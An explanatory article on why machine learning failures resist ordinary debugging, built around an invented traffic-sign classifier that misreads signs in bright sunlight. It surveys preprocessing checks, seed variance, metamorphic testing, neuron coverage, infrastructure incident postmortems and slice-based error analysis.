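# Debugging machine learning failures that ordinary software testing cannot localise, such as misclassification in bright sunlight

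## Why a trained model's failure has no faulty line of code

Debugging means finding out why a program goes wrong and fixing it. In ordinary software, the fix is usually a change to a line of code. A machine learning model's behaviour depends on numbers, called weights, that a computer has fitted to examples; nobody wrote its rules. The model can run exactly as its programmers intended and still give wrong answers on one particular kind of input. Engineers can't find out why by reading the code, so they have to work with data, measurements and experiments.

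Suppose a company builds a classifier that takes a photograph from a car's camera and outputs one of forty traffic-sign names. On 10,000 photographs with known answers, it is right 97.4% of the time. But it is right on only 70% of the 200 photographs taken in bright sunlight, compared with 98% of the other 9,800. For example, it labels a stop sign lit by low sun as a speed limit. This example, used throughout, is invented, but the kind of failure is real. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), a paper on testing neural networks, describes a Tesla on Autopilot that crashed into a trailer. The system had failed to recognise the trailer as an obstacle because of its height off the road and its "white color against a brightly lit sky".

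The company's logs would show nothing unusual. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* that machine learning systems fail silently, making wrong decisions without crashing or producing error messages. They held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners, mostly from banking and e-commerce, and catalogued what teams record about their running models. In six of the seven sessions, teams tracked summary figures for the model's predictions. In only one did they describe slices, which are subsets of the data that share a describable property, such as bright sunlight. In three others, teams split their data by ready-made labels such as device type. A team that watches only the summary figure would see 97.4% and have no particular reason to worry.

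### What training does

The invented classifier is a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic. A photograph enters as a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each point in red, green and blue. Each neuron in the network multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, and passes the result through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. The last layer produces forty scores, one per sign, and the network's answer is the sign with the highest score. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has about 25 million weights. The code that runs such a network is short and contains nothing about signs.

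Training is the procedure that sets the weights. They start out random. The computer runs a labelled photograph through the network and calculates a number called the loss, which is large when the scores are far from the right answer. Calculus then gives, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and the computer nudges all the weights that way. In symbols, one step is

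w ← w − η ∇ℓ(a)

where w stands for all the weights, a for the photograph, ℓ(a) for the loss on it, ∇ℓ(a) for the list of slopes (one per weight), and η for a small step size. In practice each step averages over a batch of photographs, and the computer takes a very large number of steps. Developers therefore shape the resulting rules only indirectly, as Pei and colleagues put it: they choose the training data, the features and the layout of the network.

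Training lowers the average loss over all the examples. If 2% of the photographs are sunlit, the average can become very low while the loss on that 2% stays high.

The company divides its 100,000 labelled photographs into three sets. Engineers use the training set of 80,000 to fit the model's weights and the development set of 10,000 to study its errors and compare versions. They keep the remaining 10,000 aside as the test set, to measure the model at the end. The sets are separate because a model can do well on the photographs it was trained on and badly on new ones. Engineers can also cause a milder form of this problem by hand. The textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025) describes a developer who measures a model on the test set, dislikes the result, reworks the model and measures it again on the same data. The developer's decision to keep working was already a training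 decision based on the test set, so the second score is no longer independent. To keep the test set independent, the engineers measured the 97.4% above on the development set.

The split doesn't protect against a gap that all three sets share. If the company's camera cars went out mostly on overcast days, each set has few sunlit photographs, and the problem barely affects the final score. Even raising accuracy on those photographs from 70% to 98% would raise overall accuracy only from 97.4% to 98.0%.

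### A written rule and an unwritten one

Kästner compares two functions. One computes a taxpayer's deductions from income and expenses, and its documentation cites the section of the US tax code it implements, so anyone who doubts an output can look up the rule. The other takes an audio file, and its documentation is only an instruction to return the text spoken in it. That instruction describes the task but provides no way to determine the right output for a particular recording. The instruction "Name the sign in this photograph" has the same limitation.

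Debugging the tax function follows the steps Zeller describes in *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs*. A programmer leaves a defect in the code, and some input makes the computer execute it. A value in memory goes wrong, and the error spreads to other values until a user sees a wrong result. To find the defect, the programmer traces this chain backwards, looking for the point where correct values become incorrect.

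Suppose the law caps a deduction at $10,000 and a customer's return shows $12,000. The programmer opens a debugger, a tool that pauses a program and displays its values, and sees that the total of expenses is right. The next step should apply the cap, but it lets $12,000 through because somebody typed the limit as $100,000. The programmer corrects the number and runs the program again, and the failure is gone. According to Zeller, nobody can call something the cause of a failure until changing it has made the failure disappear.

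The same search does not work for the stop sign in the glare, because it depends on somebody being able to tell a correct state from an incorrect one at each halt. A debugger can halt the network after the twentieth layer and display a few hundred thousand numbers, but no document gives the correct value for any of them. Every multiplication and addition came out right. Zeller writes that "in the absence of a formal specification, there are no errors, only surprises", and he was describing ordinary programs.

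Another standard debugging technique is to compare the lines of code that run in failing cases with those that run in successful ones, since a line that runs only in failures is a likely source of the bug. This does not work for a neural network, because practically every input runs the same lines. In most of the networks that Pei and colleagues tested, one randomly chosen input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

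The company trained a model because it could not write a rule for recognising stop signs. A stop sign is a red octagon, but the program receives pixel values, and the rule would have to define "red" and "octagon" in terms of them. Those definitions would have to work at noon and at dusk, for faded paint, for a sign half behind a branch, and for one that sunlight has turned almost white in the picture. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper by engineers at Google, says that machine learning is required in exactly those cases where programmers cannot express the behaviour they want in software logic without relying on outside data. The company therefore has no rule to check the model's output against.

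### When a wrong answer counts as a defect

A function that computes tomorrow's date has a bug if it gets even one date wrong, but Kästner argues that a single wrong prediction is no reason to reject a model. He recommends dropping the term "model bug" and asking whether the model fits its purpose despite its mistakes. On this view, one misread stop sign in the development set means very little, because some photographs are too blurred for anyone to read, and the company knew when it chose a model that some percentage of answers would be wrong.

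The model misclassified 60 of the 200 sunlit photographs. If sunlight made no difference, an error rate of 2% would produce about 4 mistakes. Kästner observes that a model's mistakes are usually systematic and follow from what it has learned.

Errors caused by glare are also harder to correct than random ones. A car photographs the same sign many times as it approaches, so if errors were random, correct readings from the other frames would outweigh a misreading in one. When the sun is on the sign, every frame has the same glare, so the misreading is likely to persist until the car has passed. It will probably recur at the same hour on the next clear morning.

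It is therefore reasonable to call this a defect, provided the defect is defined over a group of photographs, or slice. The company cannot specify the right output for every possible photograph, but it can require accuracy in bright sunlight to be within two percentage points of accuracy elsewhere, and it can measure that. No individual photograph can violate this requirement, because it applies to the whole slice. From here on, a systematic failure means an error rate on a slice that is clearly higher than on the rest of the data. Someone still has to decide which slices matter and how large a gap is tolerable. Kästner advises choosing slices from an understanding of the problem, because the data fields that happen to be available are a poor guide. For example, the company may well have recorded the camera's serial number but not the weather.

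### Why the cause does not sit in one place

An engineer who accepts that the code is correct might still hope to trace the failure to a few hundred bad weights out of 25 million.

The same weights process every photograph, sunlit or not, and single neurons often respond to unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50. One neuron responded strongly to lipstick and to wild boars. Another responded to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks, and a third to hedge mazes and toy-sized terriers.

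Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, also requires that intervening on the neuron change the model's behaviour for both concepts. An engineer who turned down the boar neuron to fix a problem with boars would then also change how the model handles lipstick. Mixing also seems to increase towards the output. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) compared two stages of a vision network and found that the median neuron in the deeper stage was more mixed than three quarters of the neurons in the earlier one.

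This is a matter of degree. The simple functions between layers do concentrate some meaning in single neurons, and researchers have found concepts that correspond to a consistent pattern across many neurons. Glare may have such a pattern, and engineers can sometimes edit weights directly, a remedy discussed later. But a pattern across thousands of weights that also handle everything else is far less localised than a faulty line of code.

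Changing one part of a machine learning system can also affect other parts. In a model with input features x₁ to xₙ, a change in the distribution of values in x₁ may change the weights on all the other features. Adding or removing a feature can have the same effect, as can changing a training setting or the way the data is sampled. Sculley and colleagues call this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

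The arithmetic of training shows where it comes from. Suppose the company takes one extra training step on a sunlit photograph a. The loss on some other photograph b then changes by approximately

−η ∇ℓ(a) · ∇ℓ(b)

where the dot means: multiply the two slopes for each weight, then add up all the products. If the two photographs pull the weights in broadly the same direction, the sum is positive and the loss on b falls. If they pull in opposite directions, b gets worse. Photograph b stays as it was only if the products happen to cancel, and there is no reason to expect that for every other photograph the company has. A step that helps stop signs in glare can therefore spoil some yellow warning sign at dusk that the old model got right, which is known as a negative flip.

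The same thing happens between components. Sculley and colleagues note that when several models vote on an answer, improving one can lower the accuracy of the whole if its remaining mistakes now coincide more often with those of the others. Shankar and Parameswaran (2021) write in *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* that the parts of such systems are so intertwined that it is hard to tell where a bug could lie. They add that even a team that has found every bug may have to choose among several fixes with different effects and drawbacks, none of them obviously correct.

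The same code and data can produce different models. Training uses random numbers, for instance to set the starting weights and the order of the examples, and a number called the seed determines which random numbers the computer draws. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the seed. They tested them all on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a standard image classification collection, and on artificially degraded ones.

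| Test photographs | Average accuracy of the 50 models | Standard deviation between models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightened | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Low contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The 50 models score almost the same on ordinary photographs, but the spread in their scores is 24 times as large on pixelated ones. If those scores are normally distributed, about a third of the models score below 17.3% or above 22.1%. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. They saw the same effect in networks that read photographs of the retina, whose results diverged on images from a type of camera absent from training. The 50 models share the same code, so no line of it can explain why one handles pixelation better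 than another.

The brightness row is the closest to the invented classifier, and it shows the opposite pattern. All the models lost about 15 points, and their scores stayed almost as close together as before. Every seed shared the weakness to brightness, so retraining with a new one would not have helped. Real sunlight also brings glare and hard shadows, so the experiment does not settle whether every seed would share the company's failure. To find out, the company would have to train several copies of its model and compare them on its own sunlit photographs.

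If the copies did differ, the company would have reason to be cautious about keeping the one that does best in the sun, because its lead might be partly luck. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines a related property, certified robustness, which means there is a proof that small changes to the pixels cannot change the model's answer. On images of handwritten digits, seeds that scored well on one test set also scored well on a second, but on images of frost on Mars the correlation between the two test sets was as low as 31.1%, so much of the apparent advantage was luck.

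Random seeds also make it harder to compare versions of a model. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that in medical imaging, if two runs of the same model can differ significantly, a significant difference between two different models is weaker evidence than it looks that one is better. If a new version of the sign classifier does slightly better in sunlight, the improvement may come only from its seed.

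### Why "if the image is bright" does not repair it

A programmer who knows that the failures come in bright sunlight will want to write something like this:

```
if brightness(photo) > 200:
    return ...
else:
    return classifier(photo)
```

The condition is unreliable because average brightness is high on a snowy street where every sign is readable, and it can be low when the sun is behind a sign and leaves its face in shadow. Even if the condition were perfect, the programmer would still need something to write after the first "return".

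Returning a fixed answer for every photograph in glare, say "stop", would be right for stop signs and wrong for the other thirty-nine kinds. Nobody could write a procedure by hand for reading signs in the first place, and photographs in glare are the hardest to write one for. Darkening the picture before passing it to the same classifier may help, but it will not restore detail where the camera has recorded the maximum value across a patch of the sign. Nor can anyone deduce from the code how the classifier will respond to the darkened version. Pei and colleagues show a case from DAVE-2, Nvidia's self-driving platform, in which the network correctly steered left for one image but steered right, into the guardrail, for a slightly darker version of it. The company would therefore have to measure the effect of darkening on its data, as it would for any other change to the model.

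The programmer could also call a second model, trained on bright photographs. The missing part of the program would then be another set of weights, with no more of a specification than the first. Sculley and colleagues accept a separate model as a legitimate option with drawbacks. They are more worried about small models that correct the first model's output. Each correction depends on the model beneath it, and after a few of them, improving any one part can make the whole system worse.

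The only thing code can reliably do with a bright photograph is decline to read it. It can return "no reading", consult a map or ask the driver, because none of these requires knowing what the sign is. Companies do put such hand-written rules around models. YouTube's recommendation models used to promote conspiracy videos heavily, and according to Kästner, the company eventually fixed this with hard-coded rules around the model rather than better machine learning. In the invented case, a rule that rejects every sunlit photograph would prevent all 60 misreadings in the development set, but it would also discard 140 correct readings, and the classifier would be no better at reading signs in the sun.

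## Ruling out ordinary software faults first

The invented sign classifier may have misread the 60 sunlit photographs because of an ordinary bug. The network itself has no faulty line of code, but the programs around it might. One loads the photograph, resizes it and turns it into numbers. Another picks the file of weights, and a third turns the network's forty scores into a name. A mistake in any of these programs can produce the same errors as a badly trained model. Engineers check them first because such a bug is usually easy to fix, and training on more sunlit photographs would not fix it.

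### Checks to run before blaming the data

The company's researchers wrote one program to prepare photographs for training, where they want to try things out quickly, and its engineers wrote a faster one for the car. Both programs should turn the same photograph into identical numbers. *The ML Test Score*, a 2017 paper by Breck, Cai and colleagues at Google, calls a mismatch between the two "training/serving skew" and recommends comparing their outputs example by example.

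An engineer takes a misread photograph as the camera stored it, runs it through both programs and subtracts one grid of numbers from the other. The pattern of differences usually points to the fault. If the red values in one grid equal the blue values in the other, the programs disagree about colour order, and the network in the car has been receiving red stop signs as blue. If every value differs by a factor of 255, one program scales brightness from 0 to 1 and the other leaves it at 0 to 255. Either fault would spoil photographs in all weathers, though, and the classifier is right on 98% of those taken out of the sun.

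A fault in exposure handling could spoil only the sunlit images. Suppose the program adds 20 to the brightness of every pixel and stores the result in eight bits, which hold whole numbers from 0 to 255. A pixel at 100 becomes 120. A pixel at 250 should become 270, but an eight-bit number starts again from zero after 255, so the program stores 14, and the brightest patches of the sign turn almost black. A programmer can fix this in one line by capping the value at 255.

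If both programs contain the same mistake, the differences are all zero. Breck and colleagues warn that such bugs may be almost impossible to detect once they are in both the training data and the test data. The company measured its 70% on the development set. If it used the training-time program to do so, a fault that exists only in the car cannot explain that figure, though it could still make the car perform worse. The engineer therefore also turns the prepared numbers back into a picture and looks at it.

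The engineer next checks the model version by feeding the same prepared numbers to the model in the car and the one in the office. If the scores differ by more than rounding, either the weights or the code that runs them must differ. A checksum, which is a short code computed from a file's contents, shows whether the two weight files match. A model with the right weights can still fail if the software running it is incompatible. Breck and colleagues describe a new model that needs an updated operation but is sent to an older server that lacks it. The server refuses to load the model, so engineers notice the fault.

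An engineer can check the training code by training the network on only a few sunlit photographs, say twenty, until it gets them all right. If the loss stalls well before that, the training procedure probably has a fault, such as a wrong loss formula or a step size that is far too large. Breck and colleagues recommend this kind of deliberate overfitting, as well as a faster test that takes a single training step on random data. They found that the faster test catches many mistakes in the use of software libraries. Passing these tests shows only that the network can learn, since it would normally memorise twenty wrong labels just as well.

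Finally, the engineer checks the labels of the 60 misread photographs, since glare makes signs hard for human annotators to read too. Suppose 45 of them show a speed limit sign that an annotator labelled "stop", and the model predicted "speed limit". The model then made 15 real mistakes on these 200 photographs, and its accuracy is closer to 92.5% than to 70%. The engineer should also check some of the 140 "correct" answers, because a model that has learned an annotator's mistake will repeat it and be marked correct.

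### What ordinary tests do well

Breck and colleagues compiled 28 tests for machine learning systems, seven each for the input data, model development, the infrastructure that trains and runs the model, and monitoring after release. A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for automating the test. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals, so a team can't make up for missing monitoring with excellent data checks.

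Breck and colleagues went through the list with 36 teams at Google and found that no test was used by more than 80% of them. One team discovered that a thousand-line file that produced its model's inputs was completely untested. Breck and colleagues describe the check for training/serving skew as perhaps "the most important and least implemented test", and they attribute production problems at many teams to this kind of error. Teams that worked only with images or audio felt that many of the data tests did not apply to them. Breck and colleagues replied that looking at the raw data still matters for such teams, since it can reveal backgrounds that appear suspiciously often with one label.

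Most of these tests catch faults that a programmer can state in advance, such as a value outside its range, a model that fails to load, or a training run that produces infinities. The test closest to the sunlight problem requires a team to measure quality on important slices and to block a release if, for example, the error on one slice exceeds 5%. The sign classifier, with an error of 30%, would have failed this test, but only if somebody had already put "bright sunlight" on the list of slices.

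*Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019) sorts faults that developers have encountered into 92 types in five categories: the structure of the model, the shape and format of its inputs, training, the use of graphics processors, and calls to the software library. It draws on 1,059 discussions and code changes from the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and the code-sharing site GitHub, and on interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners.

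Several types of fault match the checks above, including wrong pixel encoding, missing scaling and wrong labels. One interviewee's program loaded images with the colour channels as the first dimension of the grid instead of the last. The program still ran, and the developer called the fault "a silent bug". Missing preprocessing was the only type that ranked among the five most frequent both online and in the interviews. Programmers online most often asked about grids of the wrong shape, while developers in interviews talked much more about insufficient training data and wrong labels, problems that posting a question can rarely solve.

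A separate group of 21 developers then rated the categories. Nearly all the developers (95%) had run into problems with training data, and 78% of those who rated the effort of fixing them called it high. Fewer (62%) had run into wrongly formatted inputs, where 69% called the effort low and nobody called it high. The group is small, but the difference in effort is large enough to justify checking input formats before the training data.

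Collections of faults for testing automatic debugging tools tend to favour faults that are quick to check. Researchers often test these tools by seeding a program with artificial faults, or mutants, and *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) compares these with real ones. Under Humbatova and colleagues' categories, one of its sets contains 25 real faults. They include seven badly chosen training settings, five problems with activation functions and three cases of missing preprocessing, but no flaws in the training data. A tool that does well on such a set may still not help a company whose training data lacks sunlit photographs.

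### Three bugs that looked like a worse model

In August and early September 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, complained that its answers had got worse. Some people who wrote in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters, and others received code with obvious syntax errors. Many users noticed nothing. In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic traced the decline to three overlapping bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models.

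The first fault appeared on August 5, when a routing error began sending ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for inputs of up to a million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). It affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to the way traffic is spread across servers, and more requests were misrouted. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so one user could get poor answers for a whole conversation while a colleague was unaffected. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in this period had at least one message misrouted.

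The stray Thai and Chinese characters came from a second bug. On August 25, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to servers that use TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Engineers withdrew it on September 2.

The third bug involved the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and other code then draws one from the most likely tokens. The models did this calculation with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits because the chips work natively in that format. Two operations could then give different results for which token was most likely, and sometimes the most likely token was left out of the draw.

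Anthropic had patched a symptom of this in December 2024. In late August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code and removed the patch, believing they had fixed the cause. The patch had also been hiding a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. That method returned completely wrong results for certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together. Whether it failed depended on unrelated operations before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic eventually replaced the approximate method with an exact one, with a small loss of efficiency.

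Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not show the decline. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a bad token in the middle of an answer may not change a benchmark score. The evaluations also did not catch faults that depended on live traffic, and Anthropic has since decided to run them continuously on its production systems. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. The reports contradicted each other because each bug had different symptoms and occurred at different rates on each hardware platform. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

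These failures were also systematic, but they clustered by server type and date and were unrelated to the subject of the question. The sign company should therefore record the software version and the device with every misread photograph. If the errors begin on the day of a software update, or come from one batch of cameras, sunlight is probably not the cause.

Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), credits detailed reports from users with helping to isolate the bugs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck by an apparent absence of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of single pieces of code. He objected that the company simply planned to rely more heavily on evaluations.

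A later episode suggests that unit tests are not always enough. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes a change that should have deleted the model's earlier reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug deleted it again on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and finding the cause took more than a week. In the same period, Anthropic added an instruction that limited the length of replies. Weeks of internal testing showed no harm. After users complained, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

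### When several models share the work

A system may also contain more than one model. Suppose the company's car used one model to find and crop the sign in the picture, and a second to identify it. A misread stop sign could then result from an error in either model, or from a slightly crooked crop that a better second model would have handled. A component can also be a person, like the remote operator in Austin who gave a driverless car a wrong answer.

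In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) tried to find out which part of such a system is worth repairing. They studied a program that captions photographs in three steps. A visual detector lists words for what is in the picture. A language model, which has no access to the picture, turns those words into 500 candidate captions. A reranker then picks the caption that best fits the picture.

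Building a better version of each component to see whether it helped would have been expensive, so the researchers paid people online to imitate one. For the detector, workers corrected the list of words. For the language model, workers marked captions that were ungrammatical or made no sense, and the researchers removed these. For the reranker, workers chose the best of its top ten captions. After each repair, the rest of the system ran as before, and other workers judged the final captions. The test covered 1,000 photographs, and the full set of repairs cost $1,850.

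| Component repaired by people | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had assumed that the detector was the part to improve, but repairing the reranker gained 15.8 points, compared with 10.2 for the detector and 1.5 for the language model. These gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 gained by repairing everything, but they do not necessarily show how much of the failure each component caused.

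The system's parts depend on each other too much to credit its improvement to any one of them. For 19.2% of the photographs, most workers found no suitable caption among the reranker's ten, so even a perfect choice from those captions would have left the system at about 80.8%. It reached 86.9% only because repairs to the earlier components gave the reranker better captions to choose from.

In one case, the final caption mentioned a blender that was not in the image, an error that any one of three components could have prevented. The detector output the word "blender" with a middling score of 0.57, the language model generated an odd sentence around it, and the reranker selected that sentence.

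A correct repair could also make the caption worse. In a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer. When workers removed that word, the language model, which assigned a low probability to a bear in glasses, produced a caption about a person. Across all 1,000 photographs, correcting the detector's list of activities slightly lowered the share of satisfactory captions, from 57.8% to 57.1%.

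The method works only where people can read and correct what passes between the components. For example, a person can draw a better box around a stop sign by hand and check whether the second model then classifies the sign correctly. The numbers that pass between two layers inside a network can't be read and corrected this way.

### Software testing applied to the network itself

Programmers often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that their tests have run, because a test can't reveal a bug in a line it never reaches. For a neural network one photograph is usually enough to run every line, so Pei and colleagues proposed a substitute in 2017:

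neuron coverage = (neurons activated by at least one test input) ÷ (all neurons)

DeepXplore starts from an ordinary photograph and changes its pixels in small steps, using the same calculus as training but holding the model's weights fixed. It looks for changes that activate unused neurons and make several similar models disagree. A neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a chosen threshold. Because there is no specification of the correct output, the tool uses disagreement to detect errors. If two driving models steer left and a third steers right, at least one of them is wrong.

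DeepXplore found thousands of wrong answers in 15 models by comparing different models' answers to the same picture. Its pictures reached 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of randomly chosen ones, and retraining on them raised accuracy by up to 3%. But the comparison misses any picture on which all the models make the same mistake, which is a real risk if they were all trained on photographs taken on overcast days.

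*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) checked a model's output against a rule instead of against other models. Brightening a photograph of a road doesn't change how the road bends, so the steering angle should stay about the same. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. DeepTest applied nine such changes, including fog, rain, blurring and rotation. It brightened pictures by adding the same amount to every pixel, and raised the contrast by multiplying every pixel by the same factor. Tian and colleagues tested three of the best models from Udacity's self-driving competition and found thousands of errors. Combining the changes doubled neuron coverage on average, compared with the manual test pictures.

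Sunlight was part of their motivation. Their list of real accidents includes a car that crashed in 2014 during testing for a Hyundai competition. Its sensors had missed street signs, lane markings and even pedestrians because of rain and the direction of the sun.

Both tools used neuron coverage to guide the search for errors, but later studies found it a poor guide. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reported that models with higher neuron coverage were, if anything, slightly less robust. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) compared coverage with the number of adversarial images, which are altered to make a model fail, in 200 test sets of 1,000 images each. For one of the more elaborate coverage measures, the correlation was −0.54, so sets with higher coverage tended to contain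 fewer adversarial images. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several coverage measures with the number of faults that test sets exposed and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection.

A likely reason is that activating a neuron tests very little. Code that has never run is completely untested, but a neuron that responds to red edges will fire for almost any stop sign, in sun or shade. Whether the network misreads the sign in glare depends on how that neuron's output combines with thousands of others.

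Searching for unusual activations may still find defects that other methods miss. Yan and colleagues had shown that coverage-driven search finds fewer defects than gradient-based search, which uses the slopes of the loss to change the pixels in ways that push the model towards a wrong answer. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) revisited this comparison in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* and found that retraining with the gradient-based method did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven method had uncovered. This is a reason to keep coverage-driven tools as one source of test pictures, but a high coverage figure is still not evidence that a model is sound.

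Metamorphic testing, the idea behind DeepTest, has lasted better than neuron coverage. *Model Testing beyond Accuracy*, a set of slides for a 2025 Carnegie Mellon course, doubts that pictures made to raise neuron coverage are useful, but it teaches metamorphic testing as a standard method. The test needs no labels, so the sign company could run it on every photograph its cars have taken, brightening each one and checking whether the model's answer changes. Real sunlight does more to a picture than brighten it, so a model that passes may still fail on the road.

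## Sorting errors by shared conditions and testing whether sunlight is the cause

Once the engineers have ruled out ordinary faults, they need to find out what the misread photographs have in common. At an earlier stage of the invented example, before anyone at the company had thought about sunlight, the development set held only 5,000 photographs, and a weaker version of the classifier misread 400 of them, or 8%.

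### Tallying the mistakes by hand

*Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2022), a handbook for people who build machine learning systems, describes a procedure called error analysis. An engineer examines about 100 mistakes chosen at random from the development set. The engineer makes a spreadsheet with a row for each photograph and a column for each condition that might have made it hard to read, ticks all the conditions that apply, and adds up each column. A photograph of a distant sign in bright sun, for example, gets two ticks.

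The engineer can add columns while tagging. In Ng's example, the developers of a cat detector start with columns for dogs, great cats such as lions, and blurry pictures. After a dozen pictures, they might notice that many of the misclassified ones have an Instagram filter, so they would add a column for filters and recheck the pictures they had already tagged. In Ng's final tally, 8% of the mistakes are dogs, 43% are great cats and 61% are blurry. The total exceeds 100% because a picture can belong to more than one category.

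The sign company can use published slices to start its list of conditions. *Deep Learning Automation Risk* (2024) tests a program that finds excavators in photographs. It divides the images by conditions including lighting, weather, distance from the camera and how much of the excavator is hidden, all of which could matter for traffic signs. The company should also have a column for wrong labels.

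Ng allows a minute to review each picture, or under two hours for the hundred, but only five to ten minutes in the lesson *Carrying out error analysis*. According to the handbook, fifty mistakes give a good sense of the main kinds of error, while ten give a poor one. Ng has seen many engineers skip this review because building something feels more exciting, and warns that they may spend a month on a change that helps little.

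The tally also gives an upper limit, which Ng calls the ceiling, on how much any one project can reduce the error. Suppose the cat detector is wrong 10% of the time, and 5% of its mistakes are dogs. Fixing every dog mistake would reduce the error only to 9.5%. If half the mistakes were dogs, fixing them all could reduce it to 5%.

The method depends on people being able to do the task themselves. If the engineer can't read a sign in the glare either, looking at the photograph won't explain much about the model's mistake.

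### Why the share of errors is not enough

In the invented case, 30 of the 100 sampled mistakes show a sign in bright sun, which suggests that about 120 of all 400 mistakes were in the sun and 280 elsewhere. Whether 120 is a lot depends on how many of the 5,000 photographs are sunlit. If 30% of them were, the classifier's estimated error rate would be the same in the sun as elsewhere.

Suppose the true figure is 500 photographs, or 10%. The classifier then misreads 120 of 500 in the sun, which is 24%, and 280 of the other 4,500, which is 6.2%. The engineer can get the same result directly from the shares:

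error rate in the slice = overall error rate × (share of errors ÷ share of photographs)

Here that is 8% × (30 ÷ 10) = 24%. The engineer can't get the share of photographs from the tally of mistakes, so they also have to tag a random sample of all the photographs, including those the model classified correctly. The table shows this calculation for four conditions.

| Condition (invented data) | Share of sampled errors | Share of all photographs | Error rate with the condition | Error rate without it |
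|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town street | 60% | 70% | 6.9% | 10.7% |
| Distant sign | 35% | 20% | 14.0% | 6.5% |
| Bright sun | 30% | 10% | 24.0% | 6.2% |
| Snow on the sign | 2% | 0.2% | 80.0% | 7.9% |

Town streets account for most of the mistakes because they account for most of the photographs, but the classifier does better there than elsewhere. An engineer who looked only at the first column of figures would still start with town streets.

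The last column also gives the total error the company could expect if it reduced a slice's error rate to that of the rest of the data. For bright sun, that would mean about 89 fewer mistakes and a total error of 6.2% instead of 8%. Ng's ceiling puts the total error lower, at 5.6%, because it is calculated as if every sunlit mistake disappeared. The 6.2% is the more realistic target, since some of the signs misread in bright sun are also distant or dirty and would be hard to read in any light.

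In snow, by contrast, the classifier seems to fail on eight of ten signs, but fixing all of these errors would barely change the total. The estimate rests on two ticks in a spreadsheet, so it could easily be wrong. Even so, a car that can't read signs in snow may be dangerous. In the letter *Developing AI Products Part 3*, Ng advises teams to set a required level of performance for each slice that worries them.

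Comparing errors with correct answers can also narrow down the condition that the errors share. Kuleshov's *Model Iteration and Improvement*, from the lecture notes for a Cornell Tech course, describes a small model that reads handwritten digits and misreads 3 more often than any other digit. Placing misread 3s next to correctly read ones shows that the model fails on one particular way of writing the digit. The sign engineer could do the same with sunlit stop signs. If the misread signs all have the sun behind them and the correctly read ones have it in front, "bright sun" is too broad a description.

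### How far luck could explain the gap

The 24% error rate in sunlight is an estimate based on a random sample of 100 mistakes, of which 30 were on sunlit photographs. Another sample might have had 25 or 36. The usual margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, so probably between 21% and 39% of all the mistakes, or 84 to 156, are on sunlit photographs. That puts the error rate in sunlight at about 17% to 31%, and even 17% is more than twice the rate on the other photographs.

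The engineer can remove this uncertainty by tagging all 5,000 photographs. The computer already has a record of which ones the model misread, so it can then count the sunlit mistakes exactly. Even if there are indeed 120 mistakes in the 500 sunlit photographs, some doubt remains, because those photographs are only a sample of the sunlit signs that the company's cars will meet.

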